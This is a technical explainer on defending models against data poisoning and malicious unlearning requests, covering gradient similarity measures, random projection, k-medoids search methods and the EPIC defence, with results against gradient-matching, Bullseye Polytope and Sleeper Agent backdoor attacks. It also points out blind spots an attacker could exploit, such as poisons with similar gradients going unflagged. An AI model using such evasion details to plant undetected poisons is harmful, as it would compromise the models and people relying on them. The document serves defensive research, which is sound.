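The disadvantage is that the provider must estimate a typical gradient separately for each class. A class with 20 members provides little data for this, and an attacker who contributed much of a class has influenced that estimate. Comparing within classes also misses similarities between samples in different classes. The attack by Arazzi and colleagues spreads its trigger over several classes, so each comparison would include only some of the altered images.

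### Euclidean distance or cosine similarity

Euclidean distance depends on both the length and the direction of the gradients. Cosine similarity depends only on direction:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{g(a) \cdot g(b)}{\lVert g(a) \rVert \, \lVert g(b) \rVert}.$$

It is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The measures can disagree sharply, as these pairs of samples with label 1 show.

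| Predictions | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0.98, 0.02, 0) and (0.98, 0, 0.02) | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The top row is the pair from the worked example. It has the largest Euclidean distance of the three pairs but also the highest cosine similarity, even though the model gets one sample right and the other wrong. The model fits both samples in the bottom row almost perfectly, and they would barely change it, but their cosine similarity is the lowest of the three.

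At the output scores, the cosine similarity between the gradients of two samples of the same class can't fall below 0.5. Training on either sample raises the score of the same class, so their gradients always partly agree. Cosine similarity has more room to separate samples in the inner layers, where gradients have far more entries. This fits Vitel and Chhabra's results, where cosine similarity was often better than the plain dot product at finding noisy samples, particularly in the early and middle layers of the deeper models.

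A few very long gradients can dominate Euclidean distance. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* cites earlier work in which some outlying training examples had such large gradients that methods based on dot products overestimated their influence. If a provider first scales every gradient to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance becomes $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank pairs identically. The provider can store the original lengths separately and examine them alongside the distances.

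### Gradients too large to store

A full gradient has one entry per parameter. At four bytes per entry, the gradient of a classifier with 11 million parameters takes 44 megabytes for one image and 2.2 terabytes for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, it takes 32 gigabytes for one text and 640 terabytes for 20,000 texts. Using the output scores instead doesn't solve the storage problem for language models, because they have one score for every token (a word or part of a word) in their vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, the scores take half a megabyte for each position in the text.

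Random projection shortens the vectors while roughly preserving the distances between them. The provider draws $m$ random vectors $r_1, \dots, r_m$, whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and replaces each gradient $g$ by the $m$ numbers

$$\frac{r_1 \cdot g}{\sqrt{m}},\ \dots,\ \frac{r_m \cdot g}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The random vectors must be the same for every sample. The gradients of $a$ and $b$ illustrate why this works. Their difference is $(0.6, -0.55, -0.05)$, which has a squared length of 0.665.

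| Random signs | Projected difference | Square |
|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| +, +, − | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| +, −, + | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| +, −, − | 1.2 | 1.44 |

The remaining four sign patterns are mirror images of these and give the same squares. A single projection can be badly wrong, and the top one misses the difference entirely, but the average of the squares is exactly 0.665. With many projections the errors mostly cancel, and the typical error in a squared distance is at most $\sqrt{2/m}$ of its value, or about 0.6% for $m = 65{,}536$. The provider should keep the signs secret, because an attacker who knew them could look for changes that the projection misses.

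Projecting a long gradient onto tens of thousands of random vectors takes a lot of computation. Hashing is a variant that takes less computation because it uses each gradient entry once instead of $m$ times. It gives each parameter a random sign and assigns it to one of $m$ buckets, then adds up the signed entries in each bucket. Dot products are still right on average. With either method, the provider can no longer tell which parameters made two samples differ.

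*GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) uses compressed gradients of this kind to choose data for unlearning. It is meant for cases where somebody supplies a few examples of unwanted content and the provider has to find the related training samples, not for detecting attacks.

GRACE keeps the gradients manageable by using only a small set of parameters added to the attention layers. In one experiment with the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, there were 13.6 million of these. GRACE then compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers with random sign vectors, which cuts storage per text from 55 megabytes to about a quarter of a megabyte. The last step of the compression scales every vector to the same length, so only directions remain. A provider that wanted Euclidean distances would have to save the lengths separately.

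The selection then works as follows.

1. GRACE averages the gradients of the examples to get a "forget direction".
2. It ranks all training samples by cosine similarity to that direction and keeps a pool four times the size of the intended forget set.
3. From the pool it picks samples whose gradients, added together with positive weights, come close to the forget direction. This avoids choosing many near-copies of the same text.
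4. For the retain set, it removes the part of each remaining gradient that lies along the forget direction, groups the samples by what is left, and picks representatives from each group.

In one test, Bushipaka and colleagues hid 200 biosecurity questions among 20,000 medical ones and gave GRACE 20 of them as examples. With LLaMA, it found 82.2% of the others. RASLIK, an earlier method that ranks the same compressed gradients by cosine similarity alone, found 61.7%, and comparing the texts' meanings without gradients found 55.6%. In another test, GRACE searched for passages related to Harry Potter among about 15,000 general instructions. It found 46.7%, slightly fewer than the 47.7% found by comparing meanings. Random selection would have found under 1%.

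The biosecurity selection took 37 minutes, and the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, so comparing the gradients of 20,000 texts is practical. The retrieval rates are harder to apply to screening, because GRACE starts with examples of the content to be found, and a provider screening requests usually has no examples of the attack. Bushipaka and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when the unwanted content is varied and its gradients share no clear direction. They did not test malicious requests. If an attacker supplied the examples, GRACE would select the training samples that best matched them for unlearning.

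## Choosing representative points: k-medoids and its search methods

Without examples of an attack to search for, a provider has to judge each sample by its distance to the other samples of its class. It can do this by choosing $k$ members of the class as medoids, so that every sample has a medoid close to it. A sample that lies far from all the others tends to become a medoid itself, because no other choice brings a medoid near it. If it is not the nearest medoid to any other sample, it is an isolated medoid, and the check flags it.

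### The objective

Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the gradients of the samples in one class and $d$ the distance between two gradients. The loss of a set $M$ of $k$ medoids is

$$L(M) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{m \in M} d(m, g_j),$$

the sum of the distances from each sample to its nearest medoid. The k-medoids problem is to find the set with the smallest loss. Qian and colleagues write it with yes-or-no variables. One per sample records whether the sample is a medoid, one per pair records which medoid a sample belongs to, and every sample must either be a medoid or belong to exactly one.

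In the better-known $k$-means problem, each of the $k$ centres is the mean of its group, and the loss is the sum of squared Euclidean distances. Tiwari, Mayclin and colleagues (2020), in *BanditPAM*, give two advantages of medoids: they work with any measure of dissimilarity, including cosine distance, and each one is a real data point that a person can inspect. A mean gradient doesn't correspond to any photograph that a reviewer could open.

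A few distant points can also move a mean a long way. A medoid is less sensitive to them, as Bagaria, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Medoids in almost linear time via multi-armed bandits*, point out, and on a line it is simply the median. Take six invented gradients from one class:

$$a = (0,0),\quad b = (1,0),\quad c = (0,1),\quad d = (5,5),\quad e = (5,6),\quad f = (10,0).$$

The first three form a tight group, $d$ and $e$ form a pair, and $f$ is alone. The mean is $(3.5, 2)$, which is not one of the samples. The medoid of the whole set is $b$, with a total distance of 25.03 to the others. If $f$ moves to $(1000, 0)$, the mean moves to $(168.5, 2)$, but the medoid is still $b$.

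The reason is that moving a centre changes its distance to any point by at most the length of the move. A point 1,000 away therefore has no more influence on the centre's position than one 10 away, whereas with squared distances a point's influence grows with its distance.

This gives a limit on the damage. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the samples are outliers and the rest all lie within a distance $s$ of one another. Let $D$ be the distance from the medoid to some ordinary sample $q$. Compared with $q$, the medoid is at least $D - 2s$ farther from each ordinary sample, and at most $D$ closer to each outlier. Its total distance can't exceed that of $q$, so $(1-\alpha)(D - 2s) \le \alpha D$, which for $\alpha$ below one half gives

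$$D \le \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}\, s.$$

With 10% outliers, the medoid stays within $2.25s$ of every ordinary sample, however far away the outliers are. With 40%, the limit rises to $6s$. At 50% there is no limit, so an attacker who contributed most of a class can control where its medoid lies.

Medoids of gradients are also used in ordinary training. Vukovic and Jakovetic (2026), in *Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise via medoid mini-batch gradient sampling*, split each batch into chunks, average the gradients within each chunk, and train on the medoid of those averages. When the noise is symmetric but has such extreme values that its variance is infinite, the ordinary average of the gradients also has infinite variance, but the medoid's variance is finite if there are enough chunks. This result is for a single medoid, whereas a screen with several medoids relies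 on the opposite effect, in which an outlier gets a medoid of its own.

Finding the best set of medoids is difficult because there are so many possible sets. There are 20 ways to choose three medoids from six samples, but about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 40 from 100. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of samples. *BanditPAM++* (Tiwari, Kang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 method that came within 0.1% of the best loss on a million points, but it took several hours and works only with Euclidean distance. In practice, people settle for a good set instead of the best one.

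### PAM: build, then swap

Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM), which Kaufman and Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, has two phases. BUILD adds medoids one at a time, always choosing the sample that lowers the loss most. SWAP then tries to improve the result by exchanging medoids for other samples.

This table shows BUILD on the six gradients with $k = 3$. Each entry is the loss if that sample joined the medoids chosen so far.

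| Candidate | First medoid | Second, after b | Third, after b and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 26.88 | 23.61 | 9.07 |
| b | **25.03** | | |
| c | 25.94 | 23.47 | 9.07 |
| d | 27.95 | **10.49** | |
| e | 30.90 | 11.22 | 9.49 |
| f | 43.93 | 16.03 | **3.41** |

The outlier $f$ is by far the worst choice for the first medoid but the best choice for the third. Once $b$ and $d$ are the medoids of the two groups, the remaining loss is 10.49, and 7.07 of that is the distance from $f$ to $d$. The only way to remove this distance from the loss is to make $f$ a medoid.

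SWAP now considers all $k(n-k)$ exchanges of a medoid for a non-medoid, which here means nine. The best one replaces $b$ with $a$. Both $b$ and $c$ are 1 away from $a$, while $c$ is 1.41 away from $b$, so the loss falls to 3.00. No further exchange helps, because with any three medoids, the other three samples are each at least 1 away from the nearest medoid, so the loss can't be lower than 3.00.

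The medoids are now $a$, $d$ and $f$. Samples $b$ and $c$ belong to $a$, sample $e$ belongs to $d$, and no other sample belongs to $f$, so the check flags $f$. It doesn't flag $d$ or $e$, although both are far from the main group, because they are close to each other. Two poisoned samples with similar gradients could go unflagged for the same reason.

On larger data, SWAP can stop at a set of medoids that isn't the best one, even though no single exchange improves it. Still, Tiwari and his co-authors report that PAM has reached lower losses than other popular heuristics.

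To evaluate an exchange, the program stores each sample's distance to its nearest medoid, $d_1(j)$, and to its second nearest, $d_2(j)$. If $x$ replaces the medoid $m$, the new distance for sample $j$ is

$$\begin{cases} \min\big(d(x, g_j),\, d_2(j)\big) & \text{if } m \text{ was the nearest medoid to } j,\\[2pt] \min\big(d(x, g_j),\, d_1(j)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An implementation of the screen needs this rule because the swap formula that Qian and colleagues print is wrong. The same formula appears in the BanditPAM paper alongside correct versions. It counts the reduction in loss from adding $x$ after $m$ has been removed, but omits the increase from removing $m$. In the example, it gives a saving of 17.46 for replacing $a$ with $b$ again, when the loss would really rise by 0.41. Because the formula never gives a positive number, a program that followed it literally could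 keep swapping forever. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since the BanditPAM experiments gave the same medoids as PAM.

BUILD needs on the order of $kn^2$ distance calculations, and so does each round of SWAP. FastPAM1, a 2019 improvement, removes the factor $k$ from SWAP. For a fixed new medoid $x$ and sample $j$, the rule above gives the same result whichever medoid is removed, unless it is the medoid of $j$. FastPAM1 can therefore evaluate all $k$ exchanges that bring in $x$ in almost the same time as one, and it makes the same swaps as PAM.

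Screening class by class keeps these numbers manageable. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images and so 12.5 million distinct pairs. The provider can calculate their distances once and store them in 50 megabytes, at four bytes each. If 40% of the images (2,000) are medoids, the larger of the two shares that Qian and colleagues used, one round of plain SWAP takes about $3 \times 10^{10}$ elementary steps, while one round of FastPAM1 takes about 15 million. This would be much harder for a class with a million samples, because its distances would fill two terabytes.

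### Greedy search with a guarantee

Yang and colleagues reach the same problem from another direction. They turn the loss into a score to maximize:

$$F(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j \in S}\, \big(c_0 - d(g_i, g_j)\big),$$

where $c_0$ is a constant at least as large as the greatest distance between two samples. This is the facility-location function, named after the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. For any non-empty set it equals $n c_0 - L(S)$, so the set with the highest score is the set with the lowest loss.

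The function is submodular, meaning that adding a sample to a larger set never raises the score by more than adding it to a smaller one. In the example, adding $f$ raises the score by 9.00 when $b$ is the only medoid, and by 7.07 once $d$ has been added. For submodular functions that never decrease as the set grows, the greedy method, which always adds the sample with the largest gain, is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

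The greedy method is the same as BUILD, because the sample that raises $F$ most also lowers $L$ most. In the example, it selects $b$, $d$ and $f$, and flags $f$ without any swapping.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to the score and not to the loss. Rewritten for the loss, it becomes

$$L(S_{\text{greedy}}) \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big) L(S_{\text{best}}) + \frac{n c_0}{e}.$$

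The smallest allowed $c_0$ for the six gradients is 10.05, the distance between $c$ and $f$. With three medoids, this guarantees only that the loss is at most 24.08, slightly below the 25.03 that the single medoid $b$ gives. The actual greedy loss is 3.41. A distant outlier loosens the guarantee further because it raises $c_0$ for every sample.

Yang and colleagues give the complexity of the greedy method as $O(nk)$. This counts candidate evaluations, each of which covers all $n$ samples, so the total computation is the same as for BUILD. They mention several ways to reduce it.

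Lazy evaluation, from 1978, uses the fact that gains can only shrink as medoids are added. After $b$ has become a medoid, the gains of the others are 14.54 for $d$, 13.80 for $e$, 9.00 for $f$, 1.55 for $c$ and 1.41 for $a$. The program adds $d$ and keeps the remaining numbers as upper limits. For the next medoid, it first recalculates the gain of $e$, which has dropped to 1.00 because $d$ now covers it. It then recalculates the gain of $f$ and gets 7.07. This is above the upper limits for $a$ and $c$, so the program adds $f$ without recalculating their gains. The ordinary greedy method gives the same result.

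The stochastic greedy method, from 2015, evaluates only a random sample of about $(n/k)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ candidates in each round, so $k$ rounds take about $n \log(1/\varepsilon)$ evaluations, regardless of $k$. The guarantee falls to $1 - 1/e - \varepsilon$ and holds only on average.

The shortcut has a side effect for a screen. A particular outlier is among the sampled candidates in any one round with a probability of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/k$, so the probability that the program never considers it is about

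$$\Big(1 - \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{k}\Big)^{k} \approx \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the search would miss roughly one outlier in ten. It can't flag these outliers as isolated medoids because it never selects them as medoids. Lazy evaluation doesn't have this problem, so it is safer when the provider has enough compute to run it.

### Bandit search

Qian and colleagues use BUILD and SWAP but estimate the effect of each choice from a random sample instead of calculating it exactly. The idea comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler wants to find the slot machine with the best average payout in as few pulls as possible.

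Bagaria and colleagues applied this to finding a single medoid. Each point is an arm, and pulling the arm means computing its distance to another point chosen at random. The medoid is the arm with the smallest average distance. Points that are clearly not central need only a few pulls, which leaves more for points whose averages are close to the smallest. In one test, their method stopped after about 80 distances per point and found the true medoid in all 1,000 trials. A method that gave every point the same number of pulls needed about 650 per point to reach a 2% error rate.

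BanditPAM extends this to $k$ medoids. In BUILD, each arm is a candidate medoid, and in SWAP, each arm is a medoid paired with a possible replacement. Pulling an arm means picking a random sample and calculating how much adding the candidate or making the swap would change that sample's distance to its nearest medoid. Each search runs as follows.

1. The program draws 100 random samples and calculates the change for every candidate still in the running.
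2. It updates each candidate's average change and puts a confidence interval around it. The interval reaches $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/t}$ to either side, where $t$ is the number of samples so far, $\sigma$ measures how much the changes vary, and $\delta$ sets the tolerated error.
3. It drops every candidate whose interval lies entirely above that of another candidate, since a lower loss is better.
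4. It repeats these steps until one candidate remains. If it has drawn as many samples as the dataset contains and several are left, it calculates those exactly.

With 5,000 candidates and the $\delta$ that Tiwari and his co-authors used, the interval after the first 100 samples extends $0.39\sigma$ on either side of a candidate's average. If $\sigma$ is the same for all candidates, any whose average is more than $0.79\sigma$ worse than the leader's is eliminated at that point. Each search for a new medoid then takes on the order of $n \log n$ distance calculations instead of $n^2$.

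In Tiwari and colleagues' 2020 experiments, BanditPAM found the same medoids as PAM with up to 200 times fewer distance calculations. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, it ran four times as fast as an existing FastPAM1 program.

BanditPAM++ speeds up BanditPAM in two ways. It uses the observation behind FastPAM1 to update all $k$ possible swaps for a candidate medoid and a randomly sampled point with at most three distances. It also goes through the sampled points in the same order every time, so it can reuse stored distances. On 10,000 points with 5 to 15 medoids, Tiwari and colleagues found it 2.7 to 10.2 times as fast as BanditPAM, with identical medoids.

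These speeds date from 2020 and 2023. Other fast methods include FasterPAM (2021), which makes a swap as soon as it finds one that helps, and OneBatchPAM (2025), which compares all points with a single random batch.

### What "the same result with high probability" assumes

Qian and colleagues say that bandit search gives the same results with high probability. Under several assumptions, the underlying theorem guarantees the medoids that PAM would have chosen, which may not be the best ones.

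The theorem assumes that the changes measured for each candidate are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer. Bagaria and colleagues construct a case that breaks this assumption. Almost all distances are zero, but every point except the medoid has a distance of $n$ to at least one other point. Finding the medoid then requires computing on the order of $n^2$ distances, because a random sample usually misses the few nonzero ones. The theorem also assumes that $\sigma$ is known, but the program estimates it from the first 100 samples.

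The candidates must also differ enough for their intervals to separate. If many are nearly tied, BanditPAM calculates their values exactly, so the result is still right but the speed advantage is lost. On gene-expression data compressed to ten dimensions, where many points looked alike and extreme values were more common, the number of distances calculated grew roughly as $n^{1.2}$. The gaps between candidates also shrink as the number of medoids grows, so a screen with thousands of medoids may lose much of the speed advantage.

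Finally, the proof treats $k$ and the maximum number of swaps $T$ as constants, with $k$ much smaller than $n$. It bounds the probability of any deviation from PAM by

$$\frac{2(k + T)}{n}.$$

With ten medoids, ten swaps and 5,000 samples, this bound is 0.8%. If 40% of the samples are medoids and there are as many swaps as medoids, it is 1.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A smaller $\delta$ would fix this with little extra computation, because the interval width depends only on the logarithm of $\delta$. But the experiments used a much larger $\delta$ than the proof does, so the evidence for agreement with PAM is that the medoids matched in tests with at most 15 medoids.

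The estimated $\sigma$ is a particular concern for outliers. Suppose $f$ is one of 5,000 samples in a class and lies 7.07 from the nearest medoid. Making it a medoid lowers the loss by 7.07, but the whole reduction comes from $f$ itself. The first 100 random samples have a 98% chance of missing $f$. If they do, all 100 measured changes are exactly zero, so the program sets $\sigma$ to zero and gives $f$ a zero-width interval at zero. Suppose another candidate brings 1,500 ordinary samples 0.003 closer each. It lowers the loss by only 4.5, but nearly a third of the random samples reflect the improvement, and its interval lies entirely below zero. The program therefore drops $f$, even though choosing $f$ would lower the loss more.

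Tiwari and colleagues mention distant outliers as a case where narrow intervals save computation. This is reasonable if the goal is a low loss, because missing one outlier among thousands of samples barely changes the loss. But that outlier may be the sample that a screen is meant to find.

How often this happens depends on the number of rounds, since BanditPAM draws new samples in each. With 50 medoids in a class of 5,000, $f$ has a 37% chance of being in none of the first batches during BUILD. With 2,000 medoids, that chance is practically zero. BanditPAM++ may be more vulnerable because it keeps the same order throughout, so an outlier near the end is missing from every first batch. OneBatchPAM raises a similar concern, because choosing an outlier outside its batch as a medoid appears not to reduce the total distance.

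These risks follow from how the methods work, and the BanditPAM papers don't test for them. For classes of a few thousand samples, the provider can avoid them by storing all the distances and running FastPAM1.

### The effect of k

The number of medoids affects what the check flags more than the search method does. The table shows the medoids that BUILD and SWAP can reach for the six gradients. Where several sets have the same loss, it shows one.

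| k | Medoids | Loss | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 25.03 | none |
| 2 | a, d | 10.07 | none |
| 3 | a, d, f | 3.00 | f |
| 4 | a, b, d, f | 2.00 | b, f |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, f | 1.00 | a, b, c, f |

With two medoids, $f$ joins the group of $d$, 7.07 away, and the check misses it. With four, the check flags $f$ but also $b$, the most central sample. Sample $b$ is alone in its group because $c$, the only sample that could have joined it, is closer to $a$. Other sets of four medoids reach the same loss of 2.00, but with them the check flags $c$, or both $d$ and $e$, instead of $b$. The way the program breaks ties can therefore affect which innocent samples the provider inspects.

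Some of these false alarms are unavoidable. With $k$ medoids there are $n - k$ other samples, and each of them can keep only one medoid company. At most $n - k$ medoids have company, so at least

$$k - (n - k) = 2k - n$$

are isolated whenever $k$ is more than half of $n$. For $k = 4$ and $n = 6$, that makes at least two flags even if the class contains a single outlier, or none.

Smaller values of $k$ don't force any flags but still produce some. If each non-medoid were assigned to a medoid at random, roughly $e^{-(n-k)/k}$ of the medoids would have no other samples assigned to them. In a class of 5,000 with nothing wrong, this would flag about 450 samples if 40% of the class are medoids (22% of the medoids), and about 18 samples if 20% are. Real gradients aren't assigned at random, so the true numbers could be quite different, but the count rises steeply enough with $k$ that the flags should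 be measured on clean data first.

A small $k$ has the opposite problem, because an outlier becomes a medoid only if this lowers the loss more than another medoid among the ordinary samples would. In a large class, an extra medoid in a crowded area may bring 200 samples 0.05 closer each, which lowers the loss by 10, compared with 7.07 for choosing $f$. The search keeps placing medoids in crowded areas until another one there would lower the loss less than choosing the outlier, so the $k$ needed to isolate a given outlier usually grows with the size of the class. An outlier twice as far away would be isolated at a smaller $k$.

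The number of medoids, $k$, also has to suit the size of each class. The pseudocode of Yang and colleagues uses the same $k$ for every class, which works for CIFAR-10 because its classes are equally large. But if a dataset of 50,000 samples had ten classes of different sizes and the provider chose 1,000 medoids in each, at least 800 samples would be isolated in a class of 1,200, and the check would flag every sample in a class of 1,000. Setting $k$ as a share of each class avoids this.

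## Flagging isolated points in training data

The rule of flagging isolated medoids comes from EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), a defence that Yang and colleagues published in 2022. EPIC screens ordinary training data, not unlearning requests.

EPIC is designed to defend against targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the trained model to misclassify one particular test image, the target. The attacker alters about 1% of the training images, usually by no more than 8/255 per pixel value, and leaves their labels correct. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the training procedure and the defence, but can't influence the random starting values or the order of the data. The provider doesn't know the target and has no extra data known to be clean.

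### Why poisoned samples might end up alone

The argument starts from the same idea that Qian and colleagues use for unlearning requests, that the harmful samples must together imitate the gradient of the mislabelled target. Yang and colleagues write it as

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell\big((x_t, y_{\text{adv}}), \theta\big) \approx \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{z \in P} g(z),$$

where $x_t$ is the target, $y_{\text{adv}}$ the wrong label and $P$ the set of poisoned samples. They say this must hold for every $\theta$ that the model passes through during training.

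Two of the attacks Yang and colleagues study, gradient matching and the Sleeper Agent backdoor, aim for this match directly. Bullseye Polytope aligns the gradients indirectly, by making the poisoned images resemble the target in the model's internal features. The condition is stricter than an attacker needs, because a gradient in the right direction works even if its magnitude is wrong. Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues (2024) accordingly write the two sides as proportional in *PureEBM*. The attacker also prepares the match on a different model from the one the provider trains, so it may not last, although Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the alignment stayed high throughout training.

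Only some poisoned samples match the gradient they are meant to imitate. Yang and colleagues trained on different combinations of 500 poisoned images and looked for the smallest subset that made the attack succeed, calling the images in it effective poisons. About 8% (some 40 images) were effective when the provider trained a network from scratch. In transfer learning, where the provider keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a new last layer, about 90% were effective. Their explanation is that a small change to an image can rarely match a gradient with millions of entries, but can often match the much shorter gradient of a single layer.

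These percentages are rough. Nobody can train a model on every subset of 500 images, so 8% is the size of the smallest subset that the search found. The two figures also appear to come from different attacks, gradient matching from scratch and Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) provides a partial check, though it covers only transfer learning. Almost all of its gradient-matching poisons were effective, which supports the explanation by setting. But a considerable share of its poisons from Feature Collision, a weaker attack, failed, so the attack matters too.

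Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between images to the shape of the loss. An attacker can move the gradient a long way for images where small changes to the pixels change the loss sharply, but only part of the way where the loss is smooth. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, a later defence from the same group, is also based on the observation that attacks create small, sharp regions of high training loss.

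According to Yang and colleagues, effective poisons don't resemble one another or form a group, even though they all imitate the same gradient. Each starts from a different image and follows its own path toward the target's gradient, away from its class. Ineffective poisons stay in larger groups within the class. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the gradients of effective poisons became more similar to the target's as training went on, but they were very different from one another after a few epochs (passes through the data), before the attack had taken hold.

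Both observations can be true because only the average of the poisoned samples' gradients has to match the target gradient. In an invented example, the target is $(1, 1, 1)$ and three poisoned samples have gradients $(3, 0, 0)$, $(0, 3, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 3)$. Their average equals the target, but they are perpendicular to one another and 4.24 apart, and each has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the target. With 40 perpendicular gradients of equal length, that similarity could be as low as 0.16. Poisons that each matched the target closely could not be this scattered, because two gradients that both have a similarity of 0.9 with the target have a similarity of at least 0.62 with each other.

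But EPIC doesn't capture all of these directions. It uses the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, which depends on the sample only through $p - y$. With ten classes, $p - y$ has ten entries that add up to zero, so these gradients vary in at most nine independent directions, and 40 of them can't all be perpendicular. In practice, EPIC removes images whose predicted probabilities are unlike those of any other image in the class, and keeps any poisoned image that the model already classifies correctly and confidently.

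Whether a sample looks isolated also depends on how the provider represents it. De Gaspari and colleagues represented each image by statistics from the network's normalization layers. There, the effective gradient-matching poisons formed a cluster that overlapped almost exactly with the target's true class.

### Warm-up, medoids and repeated removal

EPIC works during training.

1. The provider trains on all the data for a warm-up period.
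2. It computes the gradients of each class and chooses that class's medoids by greedy search.
3. It assigns every sample to the nearest medoid of its class.
4. It permanently removes each medoid that has no other sample assigned to it.
5. It trains on the remaining data for a few epochs, then returns to step 2.

Yang and colleagues tested medoid shares of 10%, 20% and 30% of the data, with warm-ups of 10, 20 and 30 epochs respectively. When they trained from scratch for 200 epochs, they repeated the removal every 10 epochs. A 10% share therefore gives 500 medoids per CIFAR-10 class and up to 19 rounds of removal. In transfer learning, they repeated the removal after every epoch.

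The timing matters because, early in training, the poisons are not yet isolated and clean images have not yet formed groups. In a from-scratch run with gradient-matching poisons, most of the effective poisons were isolated at epoch 10, and most of the remaining ones at epoch 20. By epoch 80, clean images had formed larger groups. In transfer learning, the poisons separated within two epochs.

Repeating the procedure gives the provider several chances to catch a poison, but innocent samples removed along the way are never restored. The pseudocode also keeps the number of medoids fixed while the classes shrink, which could force more and more removals. Suppose a class starts with 5,000 images and always gets 1,500 medoids. Once 2,900 images are left, at least $2 \times 1{,}500 - 2{,}900 = 100$ medoids must be isolated. Removing them forces at least 200 removals in the next round, then 400,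 then 800, after which there are fewer images than medoids and every image is isolated. The accuracy Yang and colleagues report suggests this didn't happen in their own runs. A provider can rule it out by recalculating the number of medoids from the current size of the class.

### What the convergence theorem promises

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the training loss, to show that removing samples doesn't derail training. With the terms rearranged, it is

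$$L(\theta_t) \le (1 - \eta\mu)^t\, L(\theta_0) + \frac{\rho\,(2G - \rho)}{2\mu}.$$

Here $L(\theta_t)$ is the total loss on the full training set after $t$ steps, $\eta$ the learning rate, $G$ an upper limit on the length of the full gradient, and $\rho$ the largest change in that length caused by the removals. The constant $\mu$ comes from an assumption called the PL* condition,

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2 \ge \mu L(\theta),$$

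which says that the slope is steep wherever the loss is high, so training can't get stuck before the loss reaches zero. The first term of the bound shrinks to nothing, as it would with all the data. The second stays, so the theorem promises that the loss ends up within a fixed amount of zero, and that amount is small only if the removals barely change the gradient.

The proof has a gap. If the removals reversed the gradient without changing its length, $\rho$ would be zero and the bound would promise normal convergence, although every step would raise the loss. Redefining $\rho$ as the length of the difference between the full gradient and the reduced one repairs this. For a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate, one step on the reduced data then changes the full loss by at most

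$$\frac{\eta}{2} \big( \rho^2 - \lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2 \big),$$

and with the PL* condition the leftover term becomes $\rho^2 / 2\mu$. This is smaller than the original term whenever $\rho$ is below $G$. With invented values of $G = 1$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the original bound leaves a loss of 0.95 and the repaired one leaves 0.05.

Even the repaired theorem assumes a constant learning rate and the gradient of all remaining samples at every step, whereas the experiments used batches of 128 images and lowered the learning rate twice. Yang and colleagues argue that the conditions are likely to hold after the first few epochs, when the removals begin. They also found that the gradient of the remaining samples was closer to the full gradient than the gradient of a random subset of the same size was.

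The theorem also does not cover test accuracy or stopping an attack. The full training set includes the poisoned samples, so a model that perfectly matched one trained on all of it would be poisoned.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC against four attacks. They used 100 poisoned datasets each for gradient matching and for Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning, and 20 for each of the other tests. Like transfer learning, fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, but it lets all the layers change.

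| Attack | Setting | Attack success without and with EPIC | Test accuracy without and with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45% → 1% | 94.95% → 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 78.54% → 11.55% | 94.42% → 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer learning | 86% → 1% | 94.69% → 94.80% |
| Feature Collision | Transfer learning | 40% → 0% | 94.68% → 94.81% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% → 0% | 92.24% → 92.38% |

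EPIC sharply reduced the success rate of every attack. It was least effective against the Sleeper Agent backdoor, where roughly one in nine images with the trigger still fooled the model. Each success rate of zero comes from 20 datasets, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Training from scratch with EPIC lowered accuracy by 4.7 to 6.1 points, while the pretrained models lost no accuracy.

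For gradient matching, Yang and colleagues also compared EPIC with spectral signatures and activation clustering, two filters that work on the model's internal features. All models in this table trained for 200 epochs.

| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 2 h 33 min |
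| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

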